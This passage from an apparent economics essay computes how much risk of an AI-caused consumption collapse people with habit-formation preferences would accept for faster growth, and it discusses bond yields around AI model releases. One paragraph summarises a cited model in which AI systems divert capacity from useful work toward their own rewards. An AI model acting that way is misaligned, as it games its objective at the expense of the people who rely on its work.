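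The cutoff depends heavily on the assumption that growth resumes after a collapse. If the collapse also ends the AI boom, the cutoff for a 50 percent fall drops from 54 to 26 percent. This case is closer to Growiec and Prettner's scenario, in which the AI that produced the growth no longer works. With δ = 0.89, even a boom that lasts ten years before growth returns to 1.89 percent gives a V0/V1 of 1.45.

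The cutoff also depends on when the collapse comes. The formula assumes that it comes at once, before anyone has benefited from faster growth. If an 84 percent fall came after ten years instead, the cutoff in the main case would rise from 10 to 89 percent. After 18 years of growth at 10 percent, the same fall would only return consumption to its present level. Under CRRA utility, that is no worse than living at that level today, because utility doesn't depend on what people have become used to.

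If collapses can recur, the relevant number is the chance of one each year. With γ = 2 and growth that always resumes at 10 percent, people prefer the risky path if the yearly probability is below:

(e^(0.10 − 0.0189) − 1) / (K − 1) = 0.084 / (K − 1)

This formula gives an acceptable yearly risk of about 38 percent if consumption falls by 18 percent, 8.4 percent if it falls by half and 1.6 percent if it falls by 84 percent. At 8.4 percent a year, consumption has a nearly 60 percent chance of halving at least once within ten years. The discount factor δ doesn't appear in the formula, so patient and impatient people would accept the same yearly risk.

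## How much collapse risk would habit preferences accept for faster AI growth?

People with Campbell and Cochrane's preferences would accept only a small chance of an 18 percent fall in consumption in return for 10 percent growth. The cutoff probability is about 3.9 percent under the left-limit rule and 0.016 percent under the continuous-limit rule. Without habits, people with the same γ would make this trade even if the collapse were certain. The low cutoffs are sensitive to the version of the habit model, however, and some other versions give cutoffs above 70 percent.

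No published study seems to have applied habit preferences to the choice between faster AI growth and lower collapse risk, so the cutoffs below are our own calculations. The nearest studies use utility functions without habit. Jones, and separately Growiec and Prettner, study extinction with CRRA utility. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, also uses CRRA utility, with a γ of 1.45. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes losses that people survive, but its households have log utility.

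### Setting up the choice

As in the previous section, people choose between safe growth of 1.89 percent a year and growth of 10 percent a year with a probability p of an immediate, permanent fall in consumption. The fall is 20 log points, or 18 percent, and consumption then grows at 10 percent a year. We use Campbell and Cochrane's postwar parameters (γ = 2, δ = 0.89, φ = 0.87 and S̄ = 0.057) with annual time steps, and leave out ordinary fluctuations in consumption.

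We also have to decide what growth rate people are used to. Campbell and Cochrane set the trend in their habit rule equal to average consumption growth, a choice they call convenient but not essential. If the trend stayed at 1.89 percent, people would be pleasantly surprised by 10 percent growth every year, forever. It is more natural to assume they would get used to it, so we raise the trend to 10 percent on the fast path. The surplus ratio S then stays at 0.057 on both paths unless there is a collapse, so faster growth does not raise consumption relative to habit.

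With γ = 2, each year's utility is −1/(S × C). We choose units so that the first year's utility is −1 if nothing goes wrong. Lifetime utility is then −7.90 with slow growth and −5.14 with fast growth, so fast growth is worth 2.76 units. These values are the same as without habit because S is the same on both paths and cancels out.

### Three cutoffs for an 18 percent fall

Under the left-limit rule, s falls by 16.54 × 0.20 = 3.31, as in the earlier example of an 18 percent fall. The cutoff then follows:

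- First-year utility drops from −1 to −e^(3.31 + 0.20), or −33.4.
- The gap in s then closes by 13 percent a year. After t years, utility is −e^(0.20 + 3.31 × 0.87^t − 0.10t), which δ^t then discounts.
- Adding up all years gives −76.5, so the collapse costs 76.5 − 5.14 = 71.3 units.
- The cutoff is the gain divided by the loss, 2.76/71.3, or 3.9 percent.

This is the earlier cutoff formula in a different form. The multiplier K is 76.5/5.14 = 14.9, and (1.54 − 1)/(14.9 − 1) gives the same answer.

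Under the continuous-limit rule, s falls by 9.27. First-year utility is then about −13,000 and lifetime utility is about −17,500, so the cutoff is 2.76/17,500, or 0.016 percent (about one chance in 6,300).

For comparison, we drop habit and give people a constant γ of 35, the curvature of the habit model in normal times. Lifetime utility is then −1.88 with slow growth and −1.03 with fast growth, in units of first-year utility. A 20-log-point fall in consumption multiplies the fast-growth figure by e^(34 × 0.20), or 898. The cutoff is (1.88/1.03 − 1)/897, or 0.09 percent.

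| Preferences | First-year utility after the fall | K | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | certain |
| Habit, left-limit rule | −33 | 14.9 | 3.9% |
| CRRA, γ = 35 | −898 | 898 | 0.09% |
| Habit, continuous-limit rule | −13,000 | 3,411 | 0.016% |

*"Certain" means that people would accept the collapse even if it were sure to happen*

A constant γ of 35 gives a cutoff between the two habit results, but only by coincidence. The order changes for smaller falls in consumption, so a constant γ of 35 is not a usable substitute for the habit model.

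In dollars, the person who consumed $50,000 drops to $40,937. Five years later, fast growth has raised their consumption to about $67,500, compared with $55,000 under slow growth. But under the left-limit rule, only about $740 of that consumption is above habit, compared with $3,130 on the slow path. Their surplus over habit takes more than eleven years to overtake the slow path's surplus, or more than fifteen under the continuous-limit rule. Without habit, catching up took two and a half years.

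The cutoffs leave out ordinary fluctuations, and adding them back in a rough calculation lowers the cutoffs to about 3.4 percent and 0.014 percent. After a collapse, S is very sensitive to ordinary surprises, which at first halve the expected speed at which utility recovers. The omission matters less here than it does for interest rates. Campbell and Cochrane warn that analysing their economy without fluctuations would be badly misleading about interest rates, because precautionary saving is so strong.

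The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Left-limit rule | Continuous-limit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 3.9% | 0.016% |
| Fast growth is 30% a year | 8.6% | 0.030% |
| Habit's trend stays at 1.89% | 13% | 0.034% |
| Growth returns to 1.89% after the collapse | 3.3% | 0.015% |
| Consumption recovers fully in five years | 8.3% | 0.021% |
| The collapse comes after ten years | 34% | 0.14% |
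| People are more patient, δ = 0.98 | 21% | 0.09% |
| The choice comes in a recession, S = 0.028 | 0.43% | 0.0014% |
| The choice comes in a boom, S = 0.091 | 76% | 0.33% |

*Highest acceptable probability of an 18 percent fall in consumption*

### Why growth cannot make up for the danger

When γ is above one, utility has an upper limit, which is zero in this calculation. Growth of 10 percent raises lifetime utility from −7.90 to −5.14. If consumption became infinite after the first year, lifetime utility would be −1, so the gain cannot exceed 6.90. The loss has no such limit. Even infinite growth would raise the cutoff only to 21 percent under the left-limit rule and 0.05 percent under the continuous-limit rule, and part of that increase is because a collapse would then hurt for only one year.

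The same limit is why Jones's planner gained so little from infinite consumption. Habit worsens the imbalance by multiplying the loss while leaving the gain unchanged.

Surprise growth would help only a little more. Suppose that habit's trend stays at 1.89 percent, so that 10 percent growth exceeds it by about 8 points every year. S then rises from 0.057 to its cap of 0.094 within about a year and stays there. This raises the value of fast growth from 2.76 to 4.38 units. Compare a sudden gain of 20 log points with a sudden fall of the same size. Under the continuous-limit rule, the gain improves first-year utility from −1 to −0.50, and the fall worsens it to −13,000. (The left-limit rule has no sensible answer for the gain, because S would rise above one and habit would be negative.)

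The cutoff still rises from 3.9 to 13 percent in this case, mainly because people recover faster. When S is low, it responds strongly to good news as well as bad, so a single year of surprisingly fast growth after the collapse restores most of the lost surplus.

Once habit has caught up with fast growth, a slowdown alone can be harmful. If growth slowed from 10 to 1.89 percent and habit's trend stayed at 10, consumption growth would fall about 8 log points short of that trend every year. In annual steps, S would drop from 0.057 to about 0.00003 in three years, even though consumption would have risen by almost 6 percent. The end of an AI boom would then feel worse than the 18 percent collapse does under the left-limit rule. To avoid this, the row in which growth returns to 1.89 percent assumes that habit's trend slows at the same time. The habit model has no rule for how people get used to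 a new growth rate, which could matter as much as the collapse itself.

The imbalance between gains and losses depends on γ being above one. With the γ of 0.7 and long-run surplus ratio of 0.075 that fit Campbell and Cochrane's longer sample, utility in any year has a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. If everything else is unchanged, the cutoffs are then about 74 percent under the left-limit rule and 45 percent under the continuous-limit rule. Fitting these two parameters to the longer sample therefore raises the continuous-limit cutoff almost 3,000-fold and greatly reduces the disagreement between the two rules about jumps.

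### Most of the loss comes early

Habit adjusts to a collapse within years, so people feel most of the loss at the start. Under the left-limit rule, the first year accounts for 45 percent of the total loss and the first five years for 93 percent. Under the continuous-limit rule, the first year accounts for 74 percent.

What happens after the fall therefore makes little difference. If the collapse also ends the boom, the cutoff for an 18 percent fall drops only from 3.9 to 3.3 percent with habit, whereas the cutoff for a 50 percent fall halved without it. Even if consumption returned to the fast-growth path in equal steps over five years, the continuous-limit cutoff would rise only from 0.016 to 0.021 percent, because the worst year would already have happened. The left-limit cutoff rises more, to 8.3 percent, partly because S overshoots its cap as consumption recovers, the same oddity that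 made fasting attractive to Ljungqvist and Uhlig's government.

Patience matters much more, because it increases the gain proportionally more than the loss. Raising δ from 0.89 to 0.98 increases the value of fast growth from 2.8 to 17.2 units, since most of the benefit arrives decades later, but increases the loss only from 71 to 83 units. *GATE* uses discount rates of 3 to 7 percent. Its default of 5 percent corresponds to a δ of about 0.95 and gives cutoffs of about 10 percent and 0.04 percent.

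But a higher δ does not fit the rest of Campbell and Cochrane's model, because a δ of 0.98 would make the safe interest rate about minus 8 percent a year. Someone who wants to give future people more weight has to depart from the preferences inferred from markets using the model.

A collapse that comes after ten years of fast growth also does less damage, and the left-limit cutoff rises to 34 percent. About half of this effect comes from discounting and the rest from the level of consumption, which is 2.7 times as high by then, so a given proportional loss reduces utility by less. But the proportional fall in the surplus is just as large as at the start. An 84 percent fall after 18 years of fast growth was no worse than living at today's level when there was no habit, but people who had grown used to being six times as rich would find it unbearable.

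Growiec and Prettner consider dangers that grow with prosperity, including accidents with powerful technologies. In one version of their model, the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises that risk by the same amount each year. If the risk of a survivable collapse rose in this way, people with habits would not become more willing to accept it, because their cutoff depends on S, which stays constant during steady growth, and not on how rich they are. The risk would eventually exceed the cutoff.

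### Booms and recessions

The cutoff does not depend on recent history under CRRA preferences, but it depends heavily on it under habit preferences. Suppose one society has just had the two slow years of the earlier example, with growth 2 log points below trend each year, and another has just had the two fast years, with growth 2 log points above trend each year. Their levels of consumption differ by only about 8 percent.

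| | Recession | Normal times | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus ratio S | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| Sensitivity | 26.4 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| Gain from fast growth, units | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Loss from collapse, left-limit rule, units | 811 | 71 | 3.2 |
| Cutoff, left-limit rule | 0.43% | 3.9% | 76% |
| Cutoff, continuous-limit rule | 0.0014% | 0.016% | 0.33% |

Fast growth is worth slightly more in the recession than in the boom, because people have so little surplus. But the loss from a collapse is many times larger, so under either rule the society in recession accepts about 1/200 of the risk that the society in the boom accepts.

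The 76 percent figure is less reliable than the others. Sensitivity is almost zero near the cap, and the left-limit rule applies that low value to the entire fall. Exactly at the cap, an 18 percent collapse would leave S unchanged, which implausibly means that people could lose almost a fifth of their consumption after a long boom without becoming more averse to risk. The continuous-limit rule avoids this because sensitivity rises as soon as consumption starts to fall.

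Such a society would change its mind about the same technology as economic conditions changed. In normal times it might approve an AI project with a 2 percent chance of collapse, but reject it after two bad years. It could also gain from waiting, since five years of normal growth would raise the left-limit cutoff in our recession from 0.43 percent to about 1.2 percent.

A collapse would also make people far less willing to risk another. Immediately after an 18 percent fall, the left-limit cutoff for a second one is about 0.002 percent, about 2,000 times lower than before the first. The probability of another collapse might fall too, but probably by much less. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models AI systems that divert some of their capacity from useful work to their own rewards, which creates a risk of losses across the economy. In its example, a loss leaves the economy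 with 20 percent less AI capacity in the next period. Useful AI services are then scarcer and better rewarded, so the systems divert less, and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. People with the habits described here would have accepted the first risk only in a boom, and would want to shut the technology down after the loss.

### Smaller and larger collapses

Habit preferences are very sensitive to the size of the fall, as the next table shows. The last column uses the milder rule from *How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?*, in which S^(−γ) rises in proportion to the fall. To change only the response to a collapse, we take the proportional response and the speed of recovery from that draft and keep γ at 2 and S̄ at 0.057.

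| Permanent fall in consumption | Left-limit rule | Continuous-limit rule | CRRA, γ = 35 | Milder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 36% | 17% | certain |
| 18% | 3.9% | 0.016% | 0.09% | 77% |
| 50% | 0.001% | practically zero | practically zero | 18% |

For a 5 percent fall in consumption, the constant γ of 35 gives the lowest cutoff. A 1 percent fall worsens utility by 34 percent with this constant γ but by only 17.5 percent in the habit model, where habit then gradually reduces the loss. For larger falls, rising sensitivity makes the continuous-limit rule the most cautious.

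If a collapse halves consumption, the cutoff under the continuous-limit rule is less than one in 10^36, so people would refuse any growth that carried the slightest chance of it. This is absurd because people could not avoid the risk by choosing slow growth, which also carries some danger of war or depression. Several countries lost about half of their consumption in the twentieth century.

Under the milder rule, an 18 percent fall lowers S only from 0.057 to 0.032, and first-year utility from −1 to −2.2. People would accept up to a 77 percent chance of such a fall. With the draft's γ of 1.21 and discount rate of about 1.5 percent, they would accept it even if it were certain. The milder rule still makes people more cautious than CRRA utility with γ = 2 does, since it lowers the highest chance of a 50 percent fall they would accept from 54 to 18 percent. But its results also depend on how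 we treat a jump. If we apply the continuous-limit rule to the draft's equation, the highest chance of an 18 percent fall they would accept drops from 77 to about 0.65 percent.

The size of the fall also depends on whose consumption we count. In Chen's scenario, total consumption rises by half while ordinary households lose a quarter of theirs. If these households compare themselves with one another, this is a 25 percent collapse, for which the left-limit cutoff is about 1 percent. If they compare themselves with the national average, which has risen, their habit should not fall, and they would end up consuming far less than their habit, a case the model does not cover.

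### Setting the cutoffs beside other risks

Jones's planner, with the same γ of 2 and a discount rate close to our δ of 0.98, accepts a 4.9 percent chance that everyone dies in return for 10 percent growth. With that δ, the continuous-limit rule allows only a 0.09 percent chance of losing 18 percent of consumption. Taken literally, these results imply that an 18 percent fall is about fifty times worse than extinction. The two calculations use different utility functions, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, but it is a strong reason to doubt that the continuous-limit figure describes what people want. The left-limit rule allows a 21 percent chance of the same loss, which at least treats extinction as the worse outcome.

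All of these cutoffs assume that slow growth carries no risk of collapse, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise in studies of extinction. If slow growth already carried a 1 percent risk of the same collapse, the left-limit cutoff for fast growth would rise from 3.9 to 5.0 percent. Each percentage point of existing risk raises the cutoff by slightly more than a point, because a collapse does more harm when slow growth follows it.

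Nobody has published comparable estimates of how likely AI is to cause an 18 percent fall in consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites surveys in which the median probability of a much worse AI catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent, and its main case uses 75 percent for development at full speed. If a survivable collapse were as likely as the catastrophe in those surveys, people with Campbell and Cochrane's preferences and a δ of 0.89 would reject fast growth in normal times under either rule. Under the left-limit rule, they would accept it in a boom or if they were as patient as Jones's planner. Under the milder rule as the draft applies it, they would accept it even if the collapse were expected to halve consumption.

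## Can risk aversion inferred from markets guide public decisions on AI?

Market prices are useful evidence of how much people fear economic losses, but they cannot alone determine how much risk of an AI collapse a society should accept. They show how much people would pay for a little more money in bad times. A public decision also depends on harms that no private purchase can prevent, and on how much weight to give to future people and to the distress of losing a familiar standard of living. Economists who try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from bond and share prices face a related problem, because the same price can reflect a large risk that people fear mildly or a tiny one that they fear greatly.

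### Why use prices at all?

A government weighing growth against the risk of collapse needs an estimate of people's risk aversion. It could ask them about hypothetical gambles, but asset prices reflect choices investors make with their own money. Barro (2006) argues in *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty* that a model used to value economic risk should at least reproduce the main features of asset prices, since a model that gets them wrong probably misjudges the harm too.

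Barro still had to choose a utility function. Alvarez and Jermann (2000), in *Using Asset Prices to Measure the Cost of Business Cycles*, tried to avoid this by comparing the prices of two claims, one that pays the country's actual consumption each year and one that pays a smoother version of it. If the smoother claim costs 1 percent more, removing a small fraction of the fluctuations is worth that fraction of 1 percent of lifetime consumption.

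One study found that people would pay a lot to reduce overall uncertainty about consumption but little to reduce business cycles, about 0.55 percent of lifetime consumption in data for 1889–1997 and 0.30 percent for 1954–97. Most of the cost of uncertainty therefore comes from longer-lasting changes in consumption, and a permanent collapse would be one of these.

Nobody trades a claim to smoothed consumption, so Alvarez and Jermann estimated its price by fitting several stochastic discount factors to the prices of existing assets. Barro points out a similar gap in his own model, where the cost of uncertainty depends on the prices of two claims, one to the actual economy and one to an imaginary economy without uncertainty. Even if we knew both prices, we would still need the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If the claim to the imaginary economy were worth half as much as the claim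 to the actual one, his formula implies that people would give up 21 percent of output to remove the uncertainty with γ = 4, and 50 percent with γ = 2.

*The Market Cost of Business Cycle Fluctuations* estimates a stochastic discount factor from consumption and asset prices with fewer assumptions about preferences or beliefs. The method gives separate costs for different states of the economy, which is useful if risk aversion changes. But it can't show how people would value a collapse much deeper than any in the data.

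### Harms that prices leave out

Campbell and Cochrane raised a more basic problem while defending their model against the claim that it makes fasting beneficial. We can add any function of the whole country's consumption, A, to each person's utility without changing a single price:

- Utility becomes u(C, X) + v(A).
- A person chooses C but has no influence on A, so the marginal utility of their own consumption is still (C − X)^(−γ).
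- The stochastic discount factor depends only on how that marginal utility changes, so all prices stay the same.
- A collapse lowers A for everyone, so its total harm depends on v.

The function v could represent something real. Suppose a collapse led to civil war. People would dread the war, but if an extra $1,000 did little to protect a household from it, they wouldn't pay more for assets that pay out in a collapse. Prices would then understate the harm of a collapse. They could also overstate it if people find hardship easier to bear when everyone shares it.

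Individuals can't change past national consumption either, so v can also depend on habit. With γ = 2, let v = 1/(A − X) − 1/A. When everyone consumes the same amount, the habit terms cancel and total utility is the CRRA form −1/C. Investors in this society would price shares exactly as Campbell and Cochrane's investors do. But the society would be better off accepting an 18 percent collapse that was sure to happen in return for 10 percent growth. Without v, the left-limit rule says it should accept at most a 3.9 percent chance of that collapse.

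A term like v can be added to any utility function, including CRRA, so the freedom to add it gives no reason to prefer one function over another. Anyone who adds v should say what harm or benefit it represents and give evidence of its size. A government could start from what people would pay privately and add separate estimates for shared harms such as political violence. Campbell and Cochrane's conclusion that fluctuations have important welfare costs holds only if v is small, or at least does not offset the private cost.

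This reply doesn't solve the problem of measuring the size of the harm. At best, a price can show the value of one more dollar after a collapse, but the harm depends on the value of every dollar lost as consumption falls. Under the left-limit rule, an 18 percent fall makes an extra dollar about 1,100 times as valuable but that year's utility only 33 times as bad.

### Models that agree on prices but not on collapse

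Cochrane argues that nearly all current asset pricing models assume that people fear something besides low consumption, usually something resembling a recession. In a habit model it is a fall in the surplus ratio, and in Wachter's model it is a rise in the probability of disaster. Either can make shares cheap in bad times, so share prices alone do little to distinguish the two models.

To make a decision about AI, we need to distinguish between these models, because only the habit model implies that a collapse would make people much more risk averse. With Barro's γ of 4, people would accept an 18 percent fall in consumption in return for 10 percent growth, even if the fall were certain. With Campbell and Cochrane's habit preferences, they would accept it only if its probability were below 3.9 percent under one rule for jumps, or 0.016 percent under the other.

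Averaging the models doesn't help much. Suppose an official gives 90 percent weight to CRRA utility with γ = 2 and 10 percent to the habit model with the continuous-limit rule. Measured in units of one normal year's utility, the loss from an 18 percent collapse is about 1.1 in the CRRA model and 17,500 in the habit model. The weighted average is about 1,750, almost all of it from the habit model despite its small weight, and it gives a cutoff of 0.16 percent. The choice of units is also arbitrary, because prices don't determine how to compare utility between models.

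A more promising reply is to use each model only for the kind of event it was designed to explain. Campbell and Cochrane fitted their main parameters to decades without a large fall in consumption, whereas Barro and Du designed their models to include disasters. For a collapse that halves consumption, Barro's γ of 4 gives a cutoff of 16 percent and Du's milder habit rule gives 18 percent. This agreement is partly luck, since both calculations use Campbell and Cochrane's discount factor and Du's cutoff would fall sharply under the continuous-limit rule. Still, it suggests that some of the disagreement comes from applying a model of mild recessions to a collapse.

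### The weight on later decades

With Campbell and Cochrane's discount factor of 0.89, utility thirty years from now counts 3 percent as much as utility today. As a result, about 5 percent of the benefit of 10 percent growth comes after the first thirty years, compared with about 45 percent when the discount factor is 0.98.

People may be impatient about their own consumption, but this doesn't show that a government should care less about people not yet born, who have no influence on today's interest rates. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later.

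The discount factor of 0.89 in Campbell and Cochrane's model is also a poor measure of impatience, because it is that low only to offset the model's strong precautionary saving. Barro's disaster model uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.97. So even as a description of today's investors, the discount factor depends on which theory of risk we use to infer it.

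One might reply that the habit model's parameters fit market data only as a set, since the model no longer matches the interest rate if the discount factor is raised to 0.98. A government that takes its risk aversion from markets and its discount factor from ethics is using a combination of preferences that was not inferred from markets.

Greater patience also raises a question of fairness between generations. It increases the left-limit cutoff for an 18 percent collapse from 3.9 to 21 percent. Most of the loss from an immediate collapse would fall on people alive today, while much of the additional benefit would go to people decades from now. Even with slow growth, people thirty years from now would consume about 76 percent more than we do. Concern for future people is therefore a weaker argument for taking this risk than the higher cutoff suggests.

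### Should lost habits count?

Cochrane illustrates habit with a remark he overheard from a hedge-fund manager's wife: "I'd sooner die than fly commercial again." A habit model can explain why she feels this way, but it is less clear that her feelings should influence public policy.

Suppose one person consumes $50,000 and has a habit of $49,900, while another consumes $5,000 and has a habit of $4,500. With γ = 2, an extra dollar gives the richer person 25 times as much utility as it gives the poorer one. A government that counted habits in full and maximised total utility would therefore take money from the poorer person and give it to the richer one. Campbell and Cochrane designed their model to explain prices and didn't propose such a policy.

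Ignoring habits has problems too. People do suffer when they lose a familiar way of life, and some of what looks like habit may reflect commitments such as mortgages, as Chetty and Szeidl suggest. A family that loses its home has a stronger claim to sympathy than someone who has to give up private jets. Ignoring habits entirely would also discard most of the risk aversion the model infers from share prices.

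A related dispute is how long habits formed before a collapse should count. People born afterward would never have experienced the earlier prosperity, so they would form lower consumption habits. The model does not distinguish them from people who lived through the collapse, because it uses a single habit for society as a whole.

We can test how much this matters by counting lost habits for a limited time and using CRRA utility with γ = 2 afterwards. For an 18 percent fall, the left-limit cutoff is 8.3 percent if lost habits count for one year, 4.1 percent if they count for five and 3.9 percent if they always count. If lost habits never count, people would accept the collapse even if it were certain. The result therefore depends mainly on whether lost habits count at all. Later births make little difference, because the distress is worst in the first few years, when most people still remember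 life before the collapse.

This depends on how quickly people adapt. Campbell and Cochrane chose the speed to match the behaviour of share prices, without observing anyone adapt to a collapse. If adapting took a generation, births would matter much more. Adaptation also affects the benefits of AI, since people born during a boom would take its wealth for granted. Anyone who dismisses the distress of a collapse because people adapt should also ignore the temporary pleasure of sudden wealth.

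### Bond yields and AI releases

Investors' beliefs about AI could help a government estimate the risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow, and people who expect to die have no reason to save. With log utility and a discount rate of 1 percent, an increase in growth from 1 to 30 percent would raise the interest rate from 2 to 31 percent.

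Fear of a survivable collapse instead lowers interest rates, because people want to hold more safe debt, which would still pay out when they were poor.

Chow and colleagues note that growth might not affect interest rates if people cared only about how their consumption compared with the average. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, habit is external, meaning it depends on average consumption, but growth still affects interest rates because permanently higher consumption raises utility even after habit has adjusted. Raising trend growth from 1.89 to 10 percent in that model would increase the safe rate by about 16 percentage points.

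In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, with average falls of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with a shift towards earlier predicted dates for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

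Under CRRA utility with γ = 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points. With γ = 4, the implied fall in growth would be half as large, because each point of growth has twice the effect on interest rates.

In the first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had become less optimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. The July 2026 version is more cautious and discusses several other explanations:

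- **Unequal gains.** Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca's finding that the safe rate can fall to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. AI may enrich owners of risky assets while the people whose saving determines the safe rate become poorer.
- **More saving.** Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save more of their income.
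- **Safer government debt.** Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve public finances. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default.

The kind of model released may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

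Growing fear of a survivable collapse could also lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi's calculation suggests that uncertainty played little role, but it assumes a bell curve, which excludes rare disasters. Other prices give this explanation little support. Fear of a collapse should lower share prices and raise the extra interest that companies pay, but around the 17 releases, American shares mostly followed their usual pattern and the extra interest fell slightly, if it changed at all. Good news about company profits could have offset some of the fear's effect on these prices.

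Changing risk aversion doesn't easily explain the falls either. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, risk aversion changes only when consumption does, and a new AI model hardly affects national consumption within six weeks.

### How risk aversion changes the reading

Suppose that fear of a collapse of 18 percent alone caused a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the one-year safe interest rate. The fall is approximately the increase in the probability of collapse multiplied by (F − 1), where F is the factor by which a collapse raises marginal utility. The table shows the increase in probability, starting from zero, that would explain the fall.

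| Preferences | F | Increase in the yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 1.5 | 1 in 490 |
| CRRA, γ = 4 | 2.2 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Du's habit rule | 4.1 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Left-limit rule, boom | 5.4 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Left-limit rule, normal times | 1,100 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Left-limit rule, recession | 58,000 | 1 in 57 million |
| Continuous-limit rule, normal times | 170 million | 1 in 170 billion |

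The same fall in interest rates could therefore reflect a serious danger or almost none. Under the left-limit rule, the implied probability also changes by a factor of about 13,000 between a boom and a recession. Habit has a smaller effect on long-term bonds because people have time to adjust before most of the payments arrive. For a ten-year yield in normal times, the left-limit probability would be about 1 in 210,000.

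For some decisions, this uncertainty doesn't matter. A government considering whether to store a little more food for use after a collapse needs to know the value today of a dollar delivered then. That value depends on the probability of collapse times marginal utility after it, and the price of an asset that paid out only in a collapse would reveal this product directly. But deciding whether to permit a technology that might cause the collapse requires separate estimates of the collapse's probability and total harm.

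Extinction is different because no asset is useful afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the stochastic discount factor would then be zero. Bond prices could provide some evidence of how likely investors think extinction is, but not of how much they would pay to prevent it.

Risk aversion also affects estimates of AI's benefits. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred expected growth from the spending of five large technology companies. That spending rose to $381 billion in 2025, and they estimated it at about $755 billion for 2026. For this investment to break even, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. From share prices, they estimated a 4 percent yearly chance of another such boom after 2030 and long-run growth of about 7 percent a year.

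Wachter and Wachter then calculated how this chance would affect asset returns once AI dominated the economy. With risk aversion of 1, the safe interest rate would rise from 3.90 to 5.85 percent. With risk aversion of 6, it would rise only from 3.10 to 3.18 percent, because people would save more in response to the uncertainty. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against rapid AI growth if investors are very risk averse. Wachter and Wachter include ordinary economic disasters but assume that AI doesn't change their probability, so the estimates don't measure the risk of an AI collapse.

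Chen studies that risk through the prices of AI shares, which may act as insurance for households that AI makes poorer. With γ = 4 and a 1 percent yearly chance of the event that cuts household consumption by 25 percent, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly twice that of other shares. In a rough calculation that matches only the value of a dollar after the event, a yearly chance of about 0.5 percent would be enough with Du's habit rule, and about 1 in 760,000 with the left-limit rule. We therefore can't infer from a high price for AI shares how likely investors think the event is unless we know how risk averse it would make them.

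In the model, households can't buy shares in private AI companies, so they can't fully insure themselves. They may want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, although this result holds only if extinction is excluded. Instead of slowing AI, the government could promise to compensate households that lose out. If AI raised output enough, these transfers could work even if much of the money were wasted.
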